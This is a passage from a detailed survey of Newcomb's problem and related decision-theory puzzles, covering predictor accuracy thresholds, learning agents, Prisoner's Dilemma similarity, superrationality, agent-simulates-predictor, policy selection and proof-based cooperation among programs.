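Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, add noise to the reading. With a predictor of accuracy R, the probability of a full box is (2R − 1) × p + (1 − R). A perfect reader fills the box at exactly the rate p, and a guesser fills it half the time whatever p is. The chooser's average winnings are

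M × [(2R − 1) × p + (1 − R)] + K × (1 − p)

Her expected payoff changes linearly with p, at a rate of (2R − 1) × M − K. She should therefore take one box for certain if R is above 1/2 + K/(2M), and both for certain if R is below it. If R equals that threshold, every policy has the same expected payoff.

Aryal and colleagues tested this on an agent that uses infra-Bayesianism, a framework for making choices when uncertainty can't be expressed as probabilities. Such an agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across a set of possible environments. The transparent box held 1 unit, and the opaque box held 10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, so the threshold for predictor accuracy was 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it.

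The result is more a check that the program works than a discovery about how to choose. The agent had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The test also involved no deep uncertainty, so considering the worst case made no difference. The agent took one box because its designers programmed it to compare whole policies and specified how the forecast would respond to each.

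An agent that learns by trial and error may do worse. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards can depend directly on the agent's policy as well as on its acts. For example, other drivers cut off a self-driving car known to be cautious because they expect it to give way. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 units with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent takes only that box. The second box always holds 5. For any given p, taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. But the agent's average earnings across both choices are 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always takes one box.

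The learners that Bell and colleagues study estimate the reward for each act and gradually come to prefer the act with the higher estimate, which here is always two-boxing. As the learner takes both boxes more often, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and the rewards for both acts fall. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps trying every act and settles on a policy, the policy can use only acts that are best given that policy. Here the only such policy is always taking both boxes, which earns 5 when the agent could have earned 10. A learner that stops experimenting can settle on one-boxing, because it never finds out that taking both boxes would have earned more.

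The same learner would behave differently if the predictor foresaw the act itself with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. The average reward after each act would equal that act's expected value under EDT, so with these payoffs the learner should come to take one box if the accuracy is above 0.75. When the predictor reads only the policy, the act gives no further information about the forecast once the policy is known, and the learner ends up choosing as CDT recommends.

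### Randomising against several copies

With more than one copy, the best policy is no longer at the end of the line. Neal considers a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. The real person and the three copies each take one box with probability p, and their random draws are independent. The predictor fills the box if at least two copies take one box, which has probability

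q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real person's average winnings are M × q + K × (1 − p). Their rate of change as p rises is 6M × p(1 − p) − K, which is zero when

p(1 − p) = K/(6M)

With the usual sums, the chooser makes the most money on average when p = 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. If only one copy takes both boxes, the forecast doesn't change, because the other two outvote it. The real person therefore gets a small chance of an extra thousand, with a far smaller chance that two copies take both boxes and the million is withheld. On average, this policy earns only eight cents more than the million she would get by always taking one box.

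The same answer follows from the position of someone who doesn't know which of the four she is. She has a 3/4 chance of being a copy, and her choice then matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). In the earlier condition for CDT, s is 3/4 and d is 2p(1 − p). Setting the two sides equal gives

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × M = (1/4) × K

which simplifies to the same equation. If p were slightly higher, she would do better to take both boxes, and if it were slightly lower, she would do better to take one, so Neal calls the policy stable.

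He thinks this refutes the idea that the real person and her copies must all make the same choice. It does show that they can gain by choosing separately, provided their random draws are independent. If all four shared one draw, the average would again be p × M + (1 − p) × K, and always taking one box would be best. But the result doesn't count against evaluating policies, since one finds the best value of p by comparing them.

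Neal's reasoning from the chooser's own position also permits a much worse outcome. If she expects the others to always take both boxes, no single copy can change the majority. Taking one box would then gain her nothing if she is a copy and lose her K if she is real, so CDT recommends taking both. This policy is also stable, but it leaves the real person with $1,000. A theory that evaluates one policy for all four rejects it, because always taking one box would bring her $1,000,000.

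## Predictors who resemble the chooser

Another person can take the place of the simulated copy. If two people reason alike, one's decision is evidence of the other's, even if neither is trying to predict anything. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

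### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that each player in such a dilemma faces Newcomb's problem. He retells the story with boxes. Two people sit apart, and each may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. Anyone who leaves her thousand gets no reward for it, but her partner then receives a million dollars in an opaque box. Each player's winnings are:

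| | Partner leaves the thousand | Partner takes the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand (cooperate) | M | $0 |
| Take the thousand (defect) | M + K | K |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, except that the million depends on the partner's choice instead of a prediction. In both problems, someone offers the player a thousand, and nothing she does now can affect whether she also gets a million.

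Lewis removes this difference by relaxing the requirements for the prediction. It can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Putting it in the past is one way to ensure this. Nobody has to make the prediction, either. A computer could run some process and send a pulse to a machine that fills the box, without anybody forming a belief about the chooser. The million only has to depend on a process whose result could support a prediction.

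The best process of this kind is a replica of the chooser, facing a replica of her situation. Lewis allows replicas made of flesh, computer bits or marks on paper, and he allows poor ones. The most readily available replica is another person with the same choice to make, such as the partner. By Lewis's calculation, EDT recommends leaving the thousand if the partner's reliability as a predictor, averaged over the chooser's two options, is above 0.5005, which is also the threshold for the original boxes.

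David Lewis concluded that people who take one box because the predictor is reliable hold the same opinion as people who cooperate because their partner thinks like them, and he rejected it in both cases. On his view, a player should take the thousand even if she is certain that her partner will decide as she does, because her partner's decision doesn't depend on hers. He answered people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to teach anything by pointing out that Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in real life.

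The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem do not always coincide. If the partners are too different, or if both tend to choose at random, EDT and CDT agree on defecting. Lewis still called this a version of Newcomb's problem, but one without the conflict that makes the problem interesting. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) held that only some dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems and only some Newcomb problems are dilemmas. For Newcomb's problem to be a dilemma, the predictor must also have something at stake. Lewis's partner gives up $1,000 by leaving the box, whereas the usual predictor doesn't care how the game ends.

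Bermúdez objects that players in a game of strategy by definition know nothing about each other's choices, so a player's choice cannot be evidence about her partner's. Neal regards this as a dispute about terminology. Whatever we call the situation, a player may believe that her partner is like her, and she still has to decide what to do.

### How alike the players must be

Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R′ the payoff to each player when both cooperate, P the payoff to each when both defect, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R′ > P > S. Let r be the probability that the other player does what you do, whichever option you choose. Under EDT, cooperating is worth r × R′ + (1 − r) × S and defecting is worth r × P + (1 − r) × T. Cooperating is better when

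r × (R′ − P) > (1 − r) × (T − S)

which gives the threshold

r > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R′ − P)]

Cooperating gains you R′ − P if the two of you choose alike, and defecting gains you T − S if you choose differently. T − S is always larger, so the threshold is always above 1/2.

| Payoffs (T, R′, P, S) | Similarity (r) above which EDT cooperates |
|---|---|
| 1,001,000; 1,000,000; 1,000; 0 (Lewis) | 0.5005 |
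| 150; 100; 1; 0 | 0.602 |
| 5; 3; 1; 0 | 0.714 |
| 3; 2; 1; 0 | 0.75 |
| 10; 3; 2; 0 | 0.909 |

Lewis's threshold is so low because of the sums he chose. A player who cooperates gives up $1,000 and brings her partner $1 million, a thousand times as much. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she gives up 1 to bring her partner 2, and the threshold rises to 0.75. If cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, the threshold is 1/2 + c/(2b). This is the formula for Newcomb's problem with c in place of K and b in place of M, so a predictor would also need an accuracy of 0.75 if the opaque box held only twice as much as the transparent one. A peer in an ordinary dilemma must therefore be much more accurate than a predictor in Newcomb's problem with the usual sums.

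The probability of a match may also depend on what you do. Let r₁ be the probability that the other player cooperates given that you do, and r₂ the probability that she defects given that you do. EDT then recommends cooperating when

r₁ × (R′ − S) + r₂ × (T − P) > T − S

With Lewis's sums, cooperating has the higher expected value only if r₁ + r₂ exceeds 1.001, so only the average of the two rates matters, as he said. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is 3r₁ + 4r₂ > 5, so the rate of matching among defectors (r₂) matters more than the rate among cooperators (r₁). A high overall rate of matching, like a predictor's high overall accuracy, is not enough by itself to favor cooperating, since two strangers who choose independently will usually match if most people defect.

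How much evidence does a person's own choice give her about a stranger from the same population? A calculation by Neal answers this for someone who starts out thinking that cooperation and defection are equally likely. If her opinion is as firm as if she had watched n people, half of whom cooperated, then

r = 1/2 + 1/(2n + 2)

With Lewis's sums, she should cooperate under EDT as long as n is below about 1,000. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she should defect once n exceeds 4/3. If she had watched just two people, one of whom cooperated, she would put r at 0.667, which is too low to justify cooperating under EDT. EDT will therefore recommend defecting against most strangers in dilemmas with ordinary payoffs, unless the player has a particular reason to think they decide as she does.

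### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rationality itself could lead players to choose alike. In 1983 he described "superrational" players, who assume that the others are superrational too and that, in a symmetric game, they will all reach the same answer. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, so they cooperate. A superrational player in effect sets r to 1, which is above the threshold in every Prisoner's Dilemma. She defects against an opponent she does not believe to be superrational, because she then has no reason to set r to 1.

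Superrational players need not all perform the same act. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to any one of twenty people who alone sends him a telegram, so nobody wins if they all act alike. They do best if each sends a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody wins. Randomizing also helps in a prisoner's dilemma with a very large temptation. If T is $400, R′ is $100, P is $1 and S is nothing, two players who each cooperate about two thirds of the time average $133, compared with $100 if they always cooperate. The premise must therefore be that equally rational players choose the same policy, even if chance then leads them to different acts.

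Hofstadter compared the players in a prisoner's dilemma to two people doing the same sum. If both are good at arithmetic, they will get the same answer, although neither causes the other to get it. But the right answer to a sum doesn't depend on whether anyone else will find it, whereas Hofstadter's argument for cooperating relies on the other player reaching the same conclusion. The players' agreement therefore has to help determine which conclusion is correct.

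Here the argument assumes what is in dispute. If there is exactly one rational choice and both players will find it, they will choose alike, but they would also do so if the rational choice were to defect. Schmidt-Petri, in a paper first presented in 2001, uses the same symmetry only to explain why the choices match. He argues that if both players want to maximise their payoffs, the structure of the game implies that they will behave alike, so a correct prediction is unsurprising and requires no supernatural predictor. A causal theorist can accept this and expect both players to defect.

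A player can reason from matching choices to cooperation only if she assumes that the other player would match whichever option she considers, including defection. EDT and the policy-based theories allow this assumption in different ways. CDT does not, because the other player's choice would be the same whatever the first player did.

Leslie (1991) thinks the match between the players' choices is all a player needs. He imagines a universe in two halves, with a perfect double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here, since his double is bound to do the same. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other throw. He accepts that it isn't true causation but considers it just as good for getting things done, and he complains that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. The example is persuasive because the double is bound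 to match him. Two people who merely share a belief in rationality may choose differently, as the disagreement over Newcomb's problem shows, so Leslie's argument does not establish Hofstadter's premise about ordinary rational players.

### Neal's embezzlers

Neal tells the story with two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Company rules forbid them to pay themselves, so each has authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. On the morning of the payments, the rules change, and each may replace her payment with one of $1,000 to herself. They care only about money, cannot communicate, and will never face each other again. The payoffs are the same as Lewis's. Neal agrees that EDT recommends cooperating (leaving the payment alone) if cooperating raises Alice's probability that Sue will cooperate by more than 0.05 percentage points and replacing the payment lowers it by more than 0.05.

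He objects that nobody has predicted what Alice in particular will do. Sue may be a fair simulation of Alice, but she is an equally good simulation of Mary, or of any other embezzler of that type. Neal therefore compares the dilemma to his impersonal problem, in which one forecast covers everybody, and concludes that Alice should defect. If we pair embezzlers at random from one population, defectors get $1,000 more on average than cooperators, just as two-boxers end up richer in the impersonal problem.

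As with the hundred towns, the evidentialist can answer that cooperators can do better on average if some groups cooperate more than others and people meet only members of their own group. Neal grants this but replies that Alice can't control which group she belongs to.

Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, argued in 2014 that the tickle defence may fail here. The defence is that an inclination to take the money, once Alice feels it, could already give her all the evidence about Sue that the act would. But the two women may share a way of deliberating that involves chance, and not just an inclination. In that case, neither Alice's initial beliefs and desires nor her inclinations along the way screen off her choice from Sue's. She would also need to know where her deliberation ends, and she can find that out only by deciding.

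Ahmed's answer shows that EDT and CDT can really conflict in a dilemma, which Neal accepts, but it doesn't show which theory is right. The lack of an individual forecast doesn't show this either, because the only probabilities EDT uses are those of Sue's cooperation given each of Alice's choices. Neal is left with the claim that influence is what matters, which he finds easier to accept when nobody has singled Alice out.

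He suspects that moral feeling explains much of the discomfort with defecting, since Alice and Sue are indifferent to each other in the story. The payoffs make this plausible. If Alice cared more than a thousandth as much about Sue's money as about her own, she should leave the payment alone under CDT. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she would have to care more than half as much. A reader who feels that Alice should cooperate may therefore be imagining an ordinary person with a little kindness, not a selfish one who reasons evidentially.

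Neal also gives a case in which evidential reasoning about similar people counts against the cooperative act. A voter is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. She supports the liberal candidate. She thinks that conscientious people decide whether to vote much as she does, and that her decision is not evidence about anyone else's. Most conscientious people support the other candidate, so her voting would be evidence of high turnout for the other side, and under EDT she should stay at home. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre. A follower of EDT could question whether anyone would have exactly these beliefs, since the voter should expect to resemble tolerant and conscientious liberals more closely than conscientious conservatives. But if she does have them, EDT still implies that she should not vote.

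### Cooperating on a measure of similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build the players' degree of similarity into the definition of an equilibrium, rather than leaving the players to judge it themselves. In the usual Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Kundu and colleagues instead assume that if one player changes her strategy, the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise keeps her strategy. This gives a Nash equilibrium when b is 0, while at b = 1 the players choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it.

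With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind once b is above 1/2. If both players are defecting, one who switches to cooperating gets 2b on average instead of 1. This agrees with the threshold of 0.75 for r, because someone who copies you half the time and otherwise chooses at random with equal odds matches you three quarters of the time. The definition does not settle the dispute about rationality, since, as Kundu and colleagues acknowledge, a causal theorist who sees the similarity as mere correlation will still defect.

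The researchers also gave similarity scores to nine AI language models, which played the dilemma with these payoffs. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Another defected at every score. But when the researchers told five models that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two recognised them as noise. Such a score gives no reason to cooperate under any decision theory, because it is not evidence of how the other player will choose.

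Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, take a different approach that a causal theorist can accept. Two people, called principals, each send an agent with a fixed policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each agent sees a number that measures, with some noise, how different the two policies are. In the simplest case, each policy is a cut-off, and the agent cooperates if the number is at or below it and defects if the number is above it. The number is the distance between the two cut-offs plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent.

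Suppose that cooperating gives the other side G, defecting gives one's own side 1, and the noise is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If both principals choose a cut-off of 1, both agents always cooperate and each side gets G. If one principal lowers her cut-off by a small amount x, the policies differ by x, so both agents see a number that is higher by x. The other agent then defects with probability x, and hers defects with probability 2x because its cut-off is also lower. She gains 2x from her own agent's defections and loses G × x from the other's, so the change doesn't benefit her if G is at least 2.

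Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, whenever the noise is evenly spread and G is at least 2, the principals are in equilibrium in only two kinds of case. Either both cut-offs are zero or below, so that both agents always defect, or the cut-offs are equal, above zero and no higher than the maximum noise. The higher the shared cut-off, the more often the agents cooperate. If G is exactly 2 and the noise has a single peak, the cut-offs must be equal and no higher than the peak. With normally distributed noise, each agent then cooperates at most half the time, so the shape of the noise can matter as much as its size.

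With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each principal more than the other could limit her to. This includes outcomes in which one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates only two thirds of the time. More natural measures rule out such lopsided outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both sides the same payoff if the measure treats the players symmetrically, is lowest for exact copies, and gives little information about very different policies.

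Cooperative equilibria can still be hard to reach. In a more complex dilemma, neural networks that took turns adapting to each other nearly always ended up defecting. When the networks were trained beforehand to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation.

The principals don't have to reason evidentially, because each one's choice of policy influences the number that the other's agent sees. This is like a Newcomb problem in which the chooser can still affect what the predictor finds when examining them. But once an agent has seen a low number, its own action can no longer affect the other agent's, and under CDT it would defect if it were free to choose again. Cooperation therefore depends on the agents keeping to the policies their principals chose.

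### Perfect prediction equilibrium

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies one-boxing to games in which players move in turn and see every earlier move. Each player believes that the others foresee everything she does, and would also have foreseen any other choice she made. Before making a move, she must therefore ask whether the earlier players, foreseeing it, would have let the game reach her.

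In one example from Fourny and colleagues, Peter can end the game, with nothing for either player, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or defect, which gives her 2 and him −1. In standard game theory, the players reason backwards from the end. Mary would defect, so Peter ends the game and both get nothing. Fourny and colleagues instead eliminate any outcome that could not occur if everyone foresaw it. If Peter foresaw that Mary would defect, he would end the game and she would have no chance to defect, so that outcome is eliminated. Trusting Mary then gives Peter 1, while ending the game gives him nothing, so he trusts her and she cooperates.

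If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, this kind of elimination provably leaves exactly one outcome, the perfect prediction equilibrium. No other outcome is better for both players, but one player may prefer the standard solution, which is found by reasoning backwards.

Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) proposes a counterpart for games in which players move without seeing each other's choices. The method repeatedly removes outcomes that give some player less than she could guarantee herself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes where one player gets 0. Cooperating now guarantees 3, which removes mutual defection, where each player gets 1. The method agrees with superrationality in symmetric games and extends the idea to asymmetric ones, though in some games it removes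 every outcome. Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the method to games in which players have only partial information about earlier moves.

These eliminations require a predictor who is never wrong. Peter's perfect foresight, like that of the omniscient predictor in Newcomb's problem, makes some outcomes impossible, and any chance of error makes them possible again. If he can be wrong, Mary may defect after he has trusted her, which shows only that he misjudged her. Suppose he correctly foresees her policy with probability r and trusts her only if he expects her to cooperate. A policy of cooperating then earns her r on average, and a policy of defecting earns her 2 × (1 − r), so cooperating is the better policy when r is above 2/3. But when her turn comes, she already knows Peter has trusted her. Defecting then gives her 2 and cooperating gives her 1, so both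 EDT and CDT recommend defecting, however good his foresight usually is.

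## Predictors the chooser can predict

Mary knows that Peter has trusted her because she sees his move. In Newcomb's problem the forecast is hidden, but a chooser who understands the predictor well enough may be able to work it out. If the predictor knows that she will work out the forecast, she can lose the million as a result.

### Agent simulates predictor

Vladimir Slepnev posed "Agent simulates predictor" in 2011, in *Example decision theory problem*. The agent is a program with a lot of computing power. The predictor has much less, too little to run the agent and see what it does. But it knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has, and it can reason soundly from these facts. The agent knows how the predictor works and has time to run the predictor's whole calculation before choosing.

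1. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and learns the forecast.
2. It now treats the forecast as settled. The probability that the opaque box is full is either 1 or 0, and it stays the same whichever act the agent considers.
3. Taking both boxes is better by K in either case, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can foresee all this without running the agent, because the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast turns out to be. It leaves the opaque box empty.
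5. The agent correctly calculates that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets K.

Neither the agent nor the predictor has made a mistake about the other. An agent with less computing power could not have worked out the forecast, so it could have treated its choice as evidence about the forecast, taken one box and received $1,000,000, provided that the predictor could follow its reasoning. The extra computing power therefore costs the agent $999,000.

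The power harms the agent only because the predictor knows about it. If the agent had acquired it secretly, the predictor would have expected one-boxing and filled the box, and the agent could have gotten M + K. An agent that has the power but predictably ignores the result would get M.

Gary Drescher presented the case as a difficulty for updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. The theory does well when the agent learns something inconvenient through observation, because it does not update on observations. In this case, however, the agent learns the forecast by calculation alone, and the theory still uses whatever the agent can calculate.

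The strength of each side's axioms can matter as well as its computing power. In a formal model of Slepnev's, the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and has no limit on its search. The predictor considers only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent works down the list of possible payoffs from $1,001,000, looking for a proof that some act leads to each one, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. It can compute the forecast, so it can prove what two-boxing would pay. But it cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are sound, so it never proves that one-boxing would pay $1,000,000. It therefore takes both boxes, and the predictor proves that it will.

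If the agent and the predictor swap axioms and search limits, the agent takes one box. It can no longer compute the forecast, but it can prove that the forecast will match its act, and therefore that one-boxing pays M. The agent in Slepnev's model has no proof that the predictor is reliable, so it is arguably right to take both boxes, but the box is empty because the agent doesn't trust the predictor.

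### When both boxes are transparent

An agent who has computed the forecast is in the same position as a chooser who can see into both boxes. She already knows what the opaque box contains, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the forecast. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend two-boxing, whatever the box contains.

This version needs a more careful rule for the predictor, because what she does may depend on what she sees. In Drescher's version, the predictor works out what she would do if she saw the million, and fills the box only if she would then take that box alone. Suppose it is always right about this. Her policy then determines her winnings:

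| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | What the predictor does | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | fills it | M |
| Takes one box | Takes both | fills it | M |
| Takes both | Takes one box | leaves it empty | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | leaves it empty | K |

Anyone who sees the million and still leaves the thousand behind wins the million. A follower of EDT or CDT would take both if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves her box empty and she never gets the chance to do so.

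The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate for the policy to matter. Suppose it is right with probability R about what she would do on seeing the million. If she takes one box when it is full and both when it is empty, she averages R × M + (1 − R) × K. If she always takes both, she averages (1 − R) × M + K. The former is larger when

R > M/(2M − K)

With the usual sums, this threshold is about 0.50025. It is slightly lower than the 0.5005 for an opaque box because a chooser who can see that the box is empty can still take the thousand.

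Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, distinguish two ways of choosing that lead to different acts here. An agent may work out the best act given everything it has observed, as both EDT and CDT recommend. Or it may find the best policy, a rule for turning observations into acts, and then take the act that policy assigns to its observation. They argue that an agent that selects policies has an advantage, since it can always adopt the policy of acting on its observations when that policy is best. They are right about the agent's expected payoff before it observes anything, but an agent that already sees the million still gets K less by following the better policy.

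Their example of blackmail has the same structure. A researcher can foresee how a trading program will respond to threats. He has a virus that will cost him and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. Once he has released the virus, paying is cheaper than refusing, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher expects a program that follows CDT to pay, so he releases the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, he doesn't release it, because he is cautious and would lose money too.

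Slepnev's agent cannot justify taking one box by saying it might be the predictor's simulation, because the predictor reasons about the agent in general terms and never runs a copy of it.

### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

The agent could avoid the trouble by choosing a policy before it works out the forecast. Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) develops this idea for an agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent has time to run the inductor for n steps. It pauses after f(n) steps, a much smaller number, and uses its rough probabilities at that point to choose a policy. The inductor then runs for the remaining steps, and the policy specifies how to turn the improved probabilities into an act.

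The predictor has time for g(n) steps, which is also fewer than n. If f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can repeat the calculation by which the agent chose its policy, so the forecast depends on that policy. After f(n) steps, the agent does not yet know the forecast and can still see that one-boxing policies are associated with full boxes, so it chooses to take one box. Later it computes the forecast and learns that the box is full, but its policy is already to take one box anyway.

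The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent should always take one box. If it fills the box whenever its confidence is at least 95%, the agent does slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how early to choose. If the agent chooses too late, it has already worked out the forecast, and if it chooses too early, its probabilities are too crude to judge policies sensibly. One of his suggestions for f(n), the number of steps the agent takes before choosing, is the logarithm of n. With a million steps available and a base-2 logarithm, the agent would choose its policy after about 20 steps. His results concern what happens as n grows without limit, so they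 don't show that a policy chosen after 20 steps would be good.

In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier state of the inductor could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that the earliest state would have the same problem, because it would still have to choose with very little information. He thinks there is no general solution, because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its initial beliefs. Soto's point is hard to answer in general, but it matters less when the agent knows roughly how fast the predictor is, because the agent can then choose its policy early enough for the predictor to follow. A designer who knows the predictor's speed could also set f(n) in advance.

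### Whether the problem is fair

Any decision theory does badly if somebody pays agents for not following it, so such a case is no evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defended the original problem against the charge that it is unfair in this way by pointing out that the forecast depends only on what an agent decides, not on how it decides. The online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* opens with the question of whether the same defence works for Slepnev's case. In that case, the predictor can foresee an agent's choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. If two agents both take one box, one after a short argument and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, only the first can be sure of finding the million.

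One participant had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless decision theory and found that this problem fit none of them. He agreed that it did not seem fair "in spirit". Another suggested imagining a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn any consistent policy, so only the policy would matter, not the program that produced it. A third asked why anyone would exclude a problem that a decision theory might be able to solve, and proposed looking for the theory that does best on the problems agents will actually face.

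The complaint is reasonable for agents whose choices the predictor cannot predict. It does not excuse Slepnev's agent, because the predictor correctly predicts what that agent will choose. The agent would have received the million if it had taken one box in a way the predictor could foresee.

The participants also discussed a bargaining game in which better foresight is a disadvantage. A person and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows only that the agent will foresee her number, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. If she had known that it would write 5 whatever it foresaw, her best choice would have been 5 too. The game is hard to dismiss as unfair, because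 people do gain in negotiations by making a demand and leaving the other side to adjust.

### No predictor can foresee a chooser who defies it

An agent that can compute the forecast could also use it to prove the predictor wrong. Take any predictor whose calculation the agent can finish before it has to choose, and give the agent these instructions:

1. Compute the predictor's forecast for this very program.
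2. If the forecast is one-boxing, take both boxes.
3. If the forecast is two-boxing, take one box.

Every forecast the predictor makes about this agent is false. A more capable predictor would do no better, as long as the agent could still run the predictor's calculation. This is a diagonal argument, like the one Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

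Drawing the forecast at random helps the predictor only a little. The agent may be able to compute the odds of each forecast, even though it cannot foresee the draw. It can then choose the act that the predictor is less likely to have forecast, so the forecast is right at most half the time.

The argument rules out a predictor that is right about every possible chooser, including those that can compute its forecasts. It doesn't settle how well a predictor can do with the choosers it meets, since an agent that can defy the forecast may have no reason to. Slepnev's agent, for example, takes both boxes whatever it computes, so the predictor is right about it. An agent can also lose money by defying the forecast. If the predictor always forecasts two-boxing for a defiant agent, its forecast will be wrong every time, but the agent will take only the empty box and get nothing.

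Neither of two equally powerful agents can count on fully simulating the other. If agent A's calculation included a complete run of agent B's, and B's included a complete run of A's, each would have to take longer than the other, which is impossible. If they try anyway, A simulates B simulating A, and so on, and neither ever chooses.

Agents can sometimes know what a program will do without running it, just as a person can know that a long sum of even numbers is even without adding them up. They can also stop a simulation before it finishes. Both methods allow equals to predict each other well enough to cooperate.

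### Ending the regress by proof

Researchers have studied these methods mainly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Lewis argued is two Newcomb problems side by side. Each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee described a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program. But if one copy has an extra space in its text, both programs defect.

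*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for proofs about each other. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Slepnev used a result in logic called Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This case is harder to work out because the instructions seem to allow both bots to cooperate, each having proved that the other will, or both to defect, each having failed to find a proof.

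Löb's theorem is that if a system of axioms such as PA can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for some statement, it can prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove this only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a sound system to be able to prove it for every statement. For example, PA cannot prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" unless it can prove that 0 = 1. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, the theorem applied to a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

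The argument for cooperation works even if different people wrote the two FairBots. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second program cooperates if A has a proof, and the first cooperates if B has one.
2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have a proof.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, both programs cooperate, which makes "A and B" true.
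4. PA can prove step 3, because it follows from the programs' source code.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove "A and B". Each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem when the predictor is a peer. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it can prove that the agent will take one box, and the agent takes one box if it can prove that the box is full. Both proofs exist, so the agent gets M. It knows that the box is full and still gives up K, as Demski's agent does. If it were an agent that took both boxes on discovering that the box was full, the predictor could not have proved that it would take one.

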